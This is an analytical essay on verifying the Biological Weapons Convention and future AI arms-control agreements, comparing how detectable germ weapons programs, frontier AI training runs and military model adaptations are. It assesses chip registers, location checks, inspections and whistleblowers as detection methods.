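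In a statement to a General Assembly committee on 22 October, the United States (2025) repeated the idea in broader terms, speaking of using AI and other modern tools to strengthen the treaty's "enforcement, verification and implementation". American officials did not say more about what AI might do until 15 December, when they held a lunchtime event for delegates in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

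The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. According to The Trench, he suggested that AI could:

- help governments compile and improve their yearly reports
- flag worrying research
- monitor supply chains
- detect biological incidents early and help trace who was responsible
- screen orders for manufactured DNA

He also said that AI might eventually support verification, but he did not connect the two when he returned to verification at the end of his speech. The officials sidestepped a question about how to establish that an AI verification system worked. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) takes a kinder view and regards DiNanno's presence as a sign of serious political attention. That may be right, but the attention has not yet produced a plan.

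Monitoring supply chains is the item on DiNanno's list closest to what worked in Iraq. Software could compare many countries' trade records and flag unusual purchases. Finding the discrepancy in Iraq's figures for growth media took only simple arithmetic, but UNSCOM first needed the records, which foreign governments and companies gave it. An AI system would also need records, and a government with a secret program would have a strong reason to supply false ones.

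The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed on, but could help them collect, compare and interpret information. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, also sees an opportunity in AI, along with a responsibility to use it in ways that build confidence and cooperation.

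Getting governments to trust the system may be harder than making it accurate. Accused governments would want to know who built it, what data it used and why it flagged them. In 2002 American analysts looked at real photographs of trucks at Iraqi depots and inferred chemical weapons that did not exist. A system trained on the same assumptions might make the same mistake, and diplomats might find its conclusions harder to question.

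Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is pessimistic about a related idea, an agreement to limit the use of AI in making such weapons. He argues that the major powers must first share a sense of the danger, and that China and Russia currently seem unwilling to discuss it seriously with the United States. He also notes that remote verification is difficult without consent. His points also apply to the American proposal, since Russia and China would have to accept the system before "everyone" could trust it.

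### The talks in 2026

The working group had hoped to finish in December 2025, in the treaty's fiftieth anniversary year, but by then delegates had agreed on only about half of the draft report. The annual meeting of the treaty's parties the following week lasted a single day because Russia raised procedural objections.

The group met again in February 2026. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports clear agreement that the next review conference should create a new group, open to all parties, on compliance and verification, but much less agreement on what that group should discuss. Some delegates said that no verification system can work unless it is legally binding, while others wanted to consider a mix of binding and voluntary measures.

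The United States proposed verifying only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. That would have kept inspectors focused on weapons. But other delegations pointed out that the treaty has further prohibitions, and some also wanted to verify the promise of peaceful cooperation in Article X. Including that promise could shift verification from catching cheats to judging whether rich countries share enough technology.

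At the next session, in August, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". A Dutch diplomat then led small-group talks and found a compromise that borrowed language from Article I. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates accepted almost all the remaining points on what the verification talks might cover. By the end of the week they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the whole report.

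That figure makes the report's prospects look better than they are. The agreement on each paragraph is provisional, so if the whole report fails, no state has to stand by any of it. The remaining disputes include export controls, which have divided the parties for decades. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some states want easier access to materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons program. In the earlier sessions, Russia and Iran objected to the direction most delegations supported for the report.

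Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that the process "risks imploding" if they failed to agree. A few delegates have privately begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. The most obvious alternative is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would help little in finding a secret factory.

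The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The annual meeting, scheduled for 14–16 December, is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. If the session and the conference both approve the report, the parties will have a new group to discuss verification, but still no inspectors. The working group's chair has warned that any measure not ready to start in 2027 might have to wait for the 2032 conference.

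## Is military AI easier or harder to hide than a germ weapons plant?

Training one of the most capable AI models is harder to hide than a germ weapons plant because it takes a larger and more conspicuous site than any such plant. Adapting a finished model for military use is easier to hide because it needs a much smaller site, and software inside a weapon may leave no outward trace.

### Two ways to be dual-use

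*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version to military use. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When an army uses a technology widely, treaty inspections can expose unrelated secrets.

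Long-range missiles were comparatively easy to control by the 1970s, because a missile in a silo no longer looked like a space rocket and missiles had few other uses. Nuclear plants are harder to judge, since one plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear technology also has few uses, so governments could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their forces. Technology is hardest to control when it is widely used and its civilian and military versions look the same. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, modern drones and anti-satellite weapons in it. They find almost no arms control agreements there.

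They date biology's entry into the dead zone to 1953, when the molecular biology revolution began. The BWC is the only agreement they find in the zone, and they consider it flawed because of its verification problems.

They expect AI to end up there too. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in source code, and both armies and companies will use it for many tasks. This is a forecast, because their 24 cases exclude technologies that only improve other weapons. AI looks even worse than biology for inspections because it is likely to be integrated into many weapons. Germ weapons belong to specialised units, so an inspector in a germ laboratory learns little about tanks or aircraft, but one who read the code of a widely used military AI system might learn about every weapon that depends on it.

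### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that might arm in secret and another that inspects it. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by attacking.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two limits can conflict. Suppose a secret project costs 1 unit a year and has a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon worth 60. The expected gain from cheating is 10% of 60, minus the cost of 1, or 5 units. If the other side offers a reward of 10 for compliance, deterring cheating requires at least a 50% chance that the cheater loses that reward. A successful project would reveal itself, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Inspectors must provide the other 40 by catching 40 of every 90 projects that have not yet succeeded, or about 44%. If inspections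 that thorough would also show the other side where to bomb, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find that without that danger, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state can open up further. They argue that Iraq would then have had no reason to refuse inspectors. Their argument fits the later disputes over access better than it fits 1991, when Iraq was hiding real weapons.

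Negotiators can sometimes reduce the risk that inspections will reveal secrets. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. Such a sensor is harder to design for AI, because the same code may contain both the evidence of compliance and the secret.

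Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies both theories to AI and writes that large-scale training "sits uneasily between the cases" of missiles and germs. A cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial installation that others can find, but it may serve research, commercial products, intelligence and military programs. An inspector who checked what was being trained there could also learn how a company makes its most valuable product. Similar worries about trade secrets helped defeat the BWC protocol. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, expect governments to accept openness about AI roughly in proportion to the danger they see.

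### A weapon that fits on a disk

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that can be stored in a file. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1 terabyte if its developers round each parameter to one byte. Either version fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer the larger one in about 27 minutes.

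An AI model's weights are much easier to store than germs. Each copy is identical to the original, while some germs lose their strength in storage, and weights need no cold store or bunker. If a copy leaks, nobody falls ill, so no equivalent of the Sverdlovsk outbreak will alert other governments. A state could also delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere, whereas inspectors in Iraq could at least dig up fragments of destroyed bombs and count them.

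A model's weights are easier to expose than a germ weapons plant in one respect. Pasechnik could bring the British only what he knew, but a defector from an AI program might bring the whole model. Experts could run it and test what it does, which would be better evidence than testimony.

Running a model takes some equipment, usually measured in H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 1-terabyte file would need 13 of these chips and the larger one 25, plus some spare memory to run the model. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. The equipment for a single copy would therefore fit in an ordinary office building, but an army that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need data centres again.

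A state could run military AI in civilian data centres, much as the Soviet Union relied on mobilisation capacity, meaning civilian plants that could switch to weapons production in wartime. Switching a commercial data centre to military work requires loading a different file, without the pipe cleaning and new filling line that a biological plant would need.

### What a frontier training run needs

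Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes far more equipment than storing it. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. That is more than the average demand of the city of San Diego, and about 200 times the power that the American germ weapons plant X-201 and its filling plant needed. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

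A large AI data center is hard to build without anyone noticing. One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is about 3% of Britain's power supply, based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Big purchases also make news. For example, Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, described how Anthropic took over orders for gas generators worth $3.4 billion.

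A secretive state could avoid some of this publicity by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred. Chips would be a bigger problem, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, whereas the Soviet Union could make its own fermenters and growth media.

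Large training runs also need skilled people on site. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Common repairs require unplugging parts by hand. Largely for this reason, they think a state would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or in a disguised factory than under the sea.

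| Sign | Germ weapons program | Frontier training run | One copy of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 5 MW for X-201 and its filling plant | Hundreds of MW at the largest sites | Roughly 20–30 kW |
| Site | A factory or laboratory | A campus with a large cooling plant | A rack or two of computers |
| Supplies | Fermenters and growth media, which many firms sell | Advanced chips, which very few firms make | A few dozen chips at most |
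| Storage | Cold stores or bunkers | None needed for the run itself | A disk |
| Accidents | May cause an outbreak | Unlikely to harm outsiders | A leaked file makes nobody ill |
| Tests | Animals, aerosol chambers, open-air ranges | On the same computers | On computers, until someone puts it in a weapon |

### Hiding the training run

The main sign of a large AI site in satellite images is its cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), this sign fades as a site shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a small sample.

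A state could build a small site, but a training run there might take far longer. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and others set limits as low as 10²⁴. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed.

| H100s | Power | What outsiders could see | Time for 10²⁷ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
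|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130–150 MW | A large campus | 10 months | 3 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | An unusually large cooling plant | 8 years | 1 month |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 79 years | 10 months |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 790 years | 8 years |

The largest site in Epoch AI's records for June 2025 had the computing power of 300,000 H100s and could have finished the larger run in about three months. A government with 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years, and the model would be long out of date by then. So for now, a frontier training run is harder to hide than a germ weapons plant.

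However, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though one near the upper end would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so outside researchers have not mapped the rest, though intelligence agencies may know more.

Outsiders can also find a data centre without learning what it does. SatVu, a company that sells thermal images from space, published one showing activity at a large data centre in Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, but the heat could as easily have come from computers training an AI model.

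A state might do better to hide the purpose of a military AI run than the data centre it runs in. Epoch AI notes that data centres can divide their machines among several users. A military run could use part of a commercial site while the rest did real civilian work. This would be about as hard to detect as weapons work in a vaccine plant.

Early detection matters more for military AI than it did for germ weapons. UNSCOM exposed Al Hakam years after the plant had made anthrax, and could still demolish it. Daley points out that if other governments catch a training run after its owners have copied the model, they get information but no warning. Destroying the data centre would not remove the copies.

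### Adapting a model that already exists

A military may not need to train a model from scratch, because it could take a civilian one and train it further on, say, radar images or intercepted messages. The civilian model might come from a company in its own country or from a developer that publishes its weights. Either way, the expensive part of the work has a legitimate civilian purpose, as growing microbes for vaccines does.

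One proposed limit suggests how little further training might be needed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the 2025 proposal for an agreement on superintelligence would ban extra training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. At the speed assumed above, 100 H100s could do that much in 29 days. They would fit in a 12-metre container and draw about as much power as a mid-size commercial building. Smaller adaptations would be even harder to detect.

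Adapting an existing AI model for military use is easier to hide than a working germ weapons plant. A small germ laboratory might be just as inconspicuous, but it would have to scale up production before it could supply an army, whereas an adapted model only has to be copied. Most of the remaining evidence would be people and paperwork, such as the staff who did the work, contracts, security clearances and requests for military data. The army would also have to test the model, and tests with real vehicles or weapons are easier to see than tests on a computer.

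Modest further training may make a hidden model better at a military task, but it probably won't turn a weak model into a frontier one.

### Software inside a weapon

The software that lets a drone choose its own targets is even harder to detect from outside. A satellite can count drones on an airfield but can't show whether a human has to approve each strike. Vaynman and Volpe note that many military drones look like civilian ones. Two military drones of the same model could also look exactly alike even if only one had autonomous targeting.

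Inspectors sometimes had trouble identifying germ weapons too, as when UNSCOM probably mistook Iraqi germ bombs for chemical ones. But a laboratory can identify the agent in a filled bomb, and traces may survive after someone empties it. A government could hide banned AI software by installing a permitted version before inspectors arrived and restoring the original after they left, perhaps on thousands of drones at once.

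To check properly, inspectors would need access to the code and some assurance that the weapon ran it. Few armies would agree, because the code might show an enemy how to confuse the drone's sensors or avoid its attacks. Coe and Vaynman's problem is worst here because inspectors would need to see what the army most needs to protect.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that limiting how states use such technology may work better than limiting what they possess. A treaty might, for example, ban certain kinds of attack made without a human decision. Outsiders could then look for evidence of violations in what the weapons did. As Vaynman and Volpe admit, governments could respond to a violation only after the damage was done, and a single strike may not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

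### Is the physical trace disappearing?

Researchers disagree about how long training will remain visible. Baker (2023) is fairly optimistic, arguing in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. The preparations include developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets and setting up an early inspection system that governments could later strengthen.

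Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable", but their view and Baker's could both be right because they address different problems. Baker considers training on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could visit and count. Vaynman and Volpe are mostly concerned with what military AI is for, which inspectors cannot determine by counting chips.

Technical change poses the stronger challenge to Baker. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, while better hardware fits more computing power into a smaller building. If training took 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁷, a site with 1,000 H100s could train the model in ten months instead of 79 years, and the site might look like a supermarket from above. A state that started from published weights could skip most of that training.

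Developers are also learning to spread training over many smaller clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as a challenge for detection. A state could divide 100,000 chips among a hundred inconspicuous sites. It would still need as many chips and about as much total power, plus data links and a repair crew for each site. More sites and staff would also mean more chances for someone to reveal the program. Daley adds that some models perform better when given more computing time for each answer, so a state could gain new abilities without a new training run.

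Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A state that wants to match the best models must build a more conspicuous site each year, while a state content with an older level of ability needs less and less equipment. How much a military can hide therefore depends partly on whether a model a year or two behind the best is good enough for its purposes. Such a model may well be good enough to recognise vehicles in drone footage, but it may not be able to find unknown weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

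## Which detection methods from the two cases could work for AI?

Purchase records, insiders and site visits did most to expose the Soviet and Iraqi programs, and researchers have proposed a counterpart to each for agreements on AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each meant to catch a violation by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. The other three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues designed all six for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

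A rule about AI can also avoid the hardest problem with the BWC, which is judging the owner's purpose. If a treaty limits the number of operations in a training run, inspectors need to find the chips and work out what they computed, but not what the model is for.

### Counting the chips

The closest counterpart to Iraq's import records is a register of advanced chips, which would list each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, seven of which include such a register.

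Chips suit this method better than growth media did, because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A register could start from these companies' records, which a buyer cannot alter.

However, UNSCOM also knew roughly how much growth media Iraq's hospitals could use. Computing power has no similar limit, because a cloud company can plausibly want any number of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways of enforcing American export controls, and it gives a low rating to the check most like UNSCOM's, which is comparing a buyer's stated use with its line of business. Inspectors can therefore use a register to find that chips are missing, but seldom to show that a buyer has too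 many.

### A balance for a million chips

An example with invented numbers shows how a material balance for chips would work:

1. Manufacturers' records show that a state received 1,000,000 chips.
2. The state shows inspectors 940,000 of them.
3. Inspectors accept that another 30,000 have plausibly broken, which leaves 30,000 unexplained.
4. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice achieves 40% of that.
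5. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the 30,000 chips could perform 30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million operations, or about 10²⁶.

That is far above the limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations in two of the treaty proposals, but a tenth of the 10²⁷ limit in two others. The largest data centre of June 2025 could have done ten times as much in the same 100 days, and if growth has continued at the same rate, the largest site today could do about fifty times as much. The missing chips could not support a training run as large as today's biggest, but they could probably train a model as capable as the best ones of a few years ago.

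The number of unexplained chips is a small difference between large numbers, so a 2% error in the manufacturers' total could put it anywhere from 10,000 to 50,000. The allowance for broken chips matters as much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, 4,500 in a million chips would fail each year, and 30,000 failures would take almost seven years. The study covers only about five replacements a year, so the rate may be different elsewhere. But inspectors would have good reason to question a state that reported 30,000 failures in two years, and they could ask to see the broken chips.

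A million chips is not a large stock by current standards. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. Real records also have much bigger gaps than the one in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million. The untraced chips probably have many different owners, but a register started today would begin with a gap more than thirty times the size of the one in the example.

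A state might also set chips aside before it signed an agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about the scenario, quotes the scenario's estimate that if China started a year before the deal, it could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, and the United States would have no unambiguous evidence of this. The estimate is a judgement about an imagined future, but even 1% of that computing power would be a large amount.

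### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so chip smuggling tests how well outsiders can track these chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

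Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. For the first, it took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left legal channels, according to indictments and press reports, and increased this figure to account for undetected cases. For the second, it estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips in China and how many each sold. The methods gave central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but the first estimate depends heavily on a guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, that outsiders detect about a quarter of the smuggling.

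One case resembles a material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found servers holding about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators can use the gap of about 50,000 to decide where to look, though it does not prove that the missing processors went to China. Customs records can reveal similar gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

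A government cheating on a treaty would probably be harder to catch than these smugglers. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and talk to journalists. A government hiding chips from inspectors would presumably forbid both.

### Checking that the chips are where they should be

A register is useful only if inspectors can check it. Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to do this without visiting every site.

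The first method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which replies with a digital signature that only that chip can make. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Researchers have tested a simple version on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. The chips' software would cost less than $1 million to set up, and the servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. The method cannot track chips in a warehouse or on a ship, and a skilled adversary could interfere with the timing. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips.

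In the other method, inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby embassy within a day or two. Suppose a state claimed to have all of its million chips in place when 30,000 were somewhere else. If inspectors asked for 100 chips at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The owner might say a missing chip had broken, but would then have to produce the broken chip.

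Iraq explained its missing growth media with a story about rioters and recreated delivery papers. A state with missing chips could blame a fire or a lost shipment. It could also try to fool inspectors in person. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men linked to the server company Super Micro arranged for inspectors to see dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers while the real ones were in China. It also alleges that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

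A register based on manufacturers' records would probably have withstood Iraq's forgeries, because they could not change a foreign seller's records. It would also help expose a partial confession. If the state in the example admitted to hiding 20,000 chips and said that was all, another 10,000 would still be unaccounted for.

The register would have worked less well against the Soviet Union, which made many of its own supplies. A state with its own chip factories could leave some of the output off the register. To prevent this, inspectors would need to visit the factories and track chipmaking machines as well as chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips because it would be too large and complex, but a factory for older chips might be easier to hide.

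### Asking the people who know

Pasechnik had to defect to reveal what Biopreparat was for. Baker and colleagues propose making such disclosures easier by letting employees confidentially read parts of what their employer had declared and tell inspectors if it was false. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to cut off contact, and could offer anonymity and rewards. Such a program might have weakened the Soviet cover stories, since many Biopreparat employees did not know what their government was telling other countries.

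A frontier AI model requires a large staff. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models:

| Model | Named contributors | Of whom core contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 85 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 222 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 712 |

These lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres. But a large staff does not guarantee a leak. At the Soviet virus institute Vector, less than 1% of the staff had the clearance to know what the work was for. A limit on the size of training runs would make violations easier for staff to recognise, because an engineer can see that a run is enormous without knowing its purpose.

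As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will be in a position to report a violation. Baker and colleagues expect that managers and data-centre staff will still know something. They also suggest training the AI systems that do the engineering to report violations, though they admit that people could remove this behaviour. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and flood intelligence services with false information, and that human sources will become more important.

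Interviews could also expose a program if interviewees contradict one another, though a government can tell them what to say, as Iraq did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes research into better lie detectors, for use on researchers and officials who might know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews more useful, but do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Their caution seems justified, since a police state could use it on dissidents.

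*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests that world leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to join a secret project, even under orders. This would take little effort and might encourage some people to refuse. But after President Yeltsin banned the Soviet program in 1992, many of the people who had run it kept their jobs.

The Soviet Union would probably never have allowed private meetings between its weapons scientists and foreign inspectors. Iraq had to accept interviews, but its witnesses were afraid. Insiders are most useful when a government has admitted only part of what it did. Iraq, for example, hurried to admit that it had filled weapons with biological agents once Hussein Kamel was in Jordan and could reveal it. A government asked to allow interviews about AI might demand interviews with employees of foreign AI companies in return. A fair agreement would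 have to allow these, and the companies would worry about exposing their secrets.

### How long do large projects stay secret?

In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and that one year was a more realistic assumption. FAS contrasts this with the opposite view of Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War. Bush pointed to a method of detecting submarines that the United States had kept secret for years. Both opinions are about pieces of information, and a whole project may be easier or harder to hide.

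The atomic bomb project of the Second World War shows that detecting a secret program depends heavily on who is looking. The project's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Soviet spies learned a great deal about the bomb, while most Americans first heard of it when the United States used one in August 1945.

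Both germ programs stayed secret longer than the task force's estimate would suggest. Biopreparat's purpose was hidden for about fifteen years and Al Hakam's for about seven, although foreign governments had suspicions earlier.

The average time it took to discover known secret projects is probably too low an estimate for all secret projects, because it leaves out those that are still hidden. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, similarly argues that organisations underestimate how many spies there are because the best may never be found. Suppose there have been ten secret projects. Six were discovered after an average of 8 years, and the other four are still hidden after 20 years. A historian who knew about only those six would calculate an average of 8 years, but the true average is at least 12.8. There seems to be no reliable estimate for large projects that corrects for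 this.

Even a leak within a year might come too late for AI. The training run in the chip example took 100 days, and afterwards its owners could copy the model. Insiders would have a better chance of stopping a run if they came forward while workers were still building the data centre or installing the chips.

### Inside the data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as ready to use, though it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and check that the machines work. They cannot see what the chips are computing, just as UNSCOM's cameras at Al Hakam could not show what the plant had made before the war.

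Baker and colleagues propose something like a material balance for computing time. A developer would declare each large job, along with its code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors would re-run randomly chosen parts of the job on computers they trusted and check that the results roughly matched. Sensors on the chips would measure power use, so that inspectors could estimate the total work done. If the declared jobs accounted for only part of that work, the site would also have been running undeclared jobs.

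| Measure | Current state |
|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | Ready to use |
| Tamper-evident cameras | In use at nuclear sites |
| Location checks by signal delay | Prototype tested |
| Re-running parts of a declared job | Research, because a developer might be able to fake the results |
| Power and other sensors | Research, because nobody can yet reliably infer a chip's work from them |
| Devices that read data between chips | Research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
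| Security features in the chips | On sale, but probably not secure enough against a government |

The last item is far from ready. Chips with suitable security features could keep signed records of their own work, which would give inspectors the most complete view. But in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

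The research also aims to solve the problem that made Pfizer reluctant to admit Russian visitors. In a form of managed access, inspectors could supply and guard a set of computers, while the host controlled everything that left the room. The host's model and the inspectors' tests would go in, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a confidential safety test of this general kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

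Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. An article in War on the Rocks is more doubtful, arguing that each extra assurance may expose something valuable, while limits on exposure leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. The trilateral talks with Russia ran into a similar problem over limits on sampling. Better technology could reduce this conflict between assurance and secrecy, but the host would still have to trust a rival's equipment.

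### Delay, narrow sites and demands for reciprocity

The Soviet Union had months to prepare for its first visitors. Preparing a data centre would be even easier, because staff could stop a banned job and delete the files. Continuous monitoring is the best way to counter this, since a host cannot alter last month's power readings if inspectors already have them. Such monitoring would also have helped in Iraq, where staff removed files and wiped computers before inspectors arrived.

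Russia also limited the visits by treating neighbouring organisations as separate sites. Many companies may share one data centre, so a host could open one customer's machines and refuse access to the rest. An agreement would need to cover every advanced chip at the location. Inspectors could also check the building's plans and visit during construction to make sure it had no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

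Even a thorough inspection of declared sites is not enough. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear program partly because it concentrated on inspecting individual facilities. It later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Inspectors looking for military AI would likewise need chip records, satellite images and insiders to find data centres that a state had not declared.

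Demands for reciprocity would be especially hard for the United States to meet, because private companies own many of its largest data centres. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on equal access before either side accuses the other. The visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went well partly because government advisers were there to help. But no inspection method works if a government refuses to admit anyone, as the Soviet and Russian military did.

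A civilian cover story would matter less than it did for biological weapons if a treaty limited all AI training above a certain size. If the treaty allowed large civilian training runs but banned military ones, inspectors would again have to judge the owner's intent.

### Small military adaptations

Most of these methods could help detect a frontier training run, but few could detect the adaptation of an existing model for military use. The earlier estimate was that such an adaptation would take 100 H100s about a month. That is 0.01% of the chips in the hypothetical balance, far less than the likely error in the records.

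Measurements inside a data centre would have the same problem. If a site with 10,000 chips ran for 100 days and inspectors could account for 98% of the work, the remaining 2% could still include about 7 × 10²³ operations, at the speed assumed above. That is much too little to train a frontier model, but it is seven times the limit that one treaty proposal sets for further training of an existing model.

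| Method | Frontier training run | Small military adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Yes, if it covers nearly all chips | No |
| Location checks | Yes, for registered chips | No, because the chips need not move |
| Data-centre visits | Yes, at sites inspectors know about | No |
| Re-running jobs and measuring power | Yes, once the methods work | No, because the work is within the margin of error |
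| Chip security features and devices that read data between chips | Yes, once they are secure | Perhaps, if the model never leaves monitored chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, though perhaps too late | Perhaps, but few people would know |

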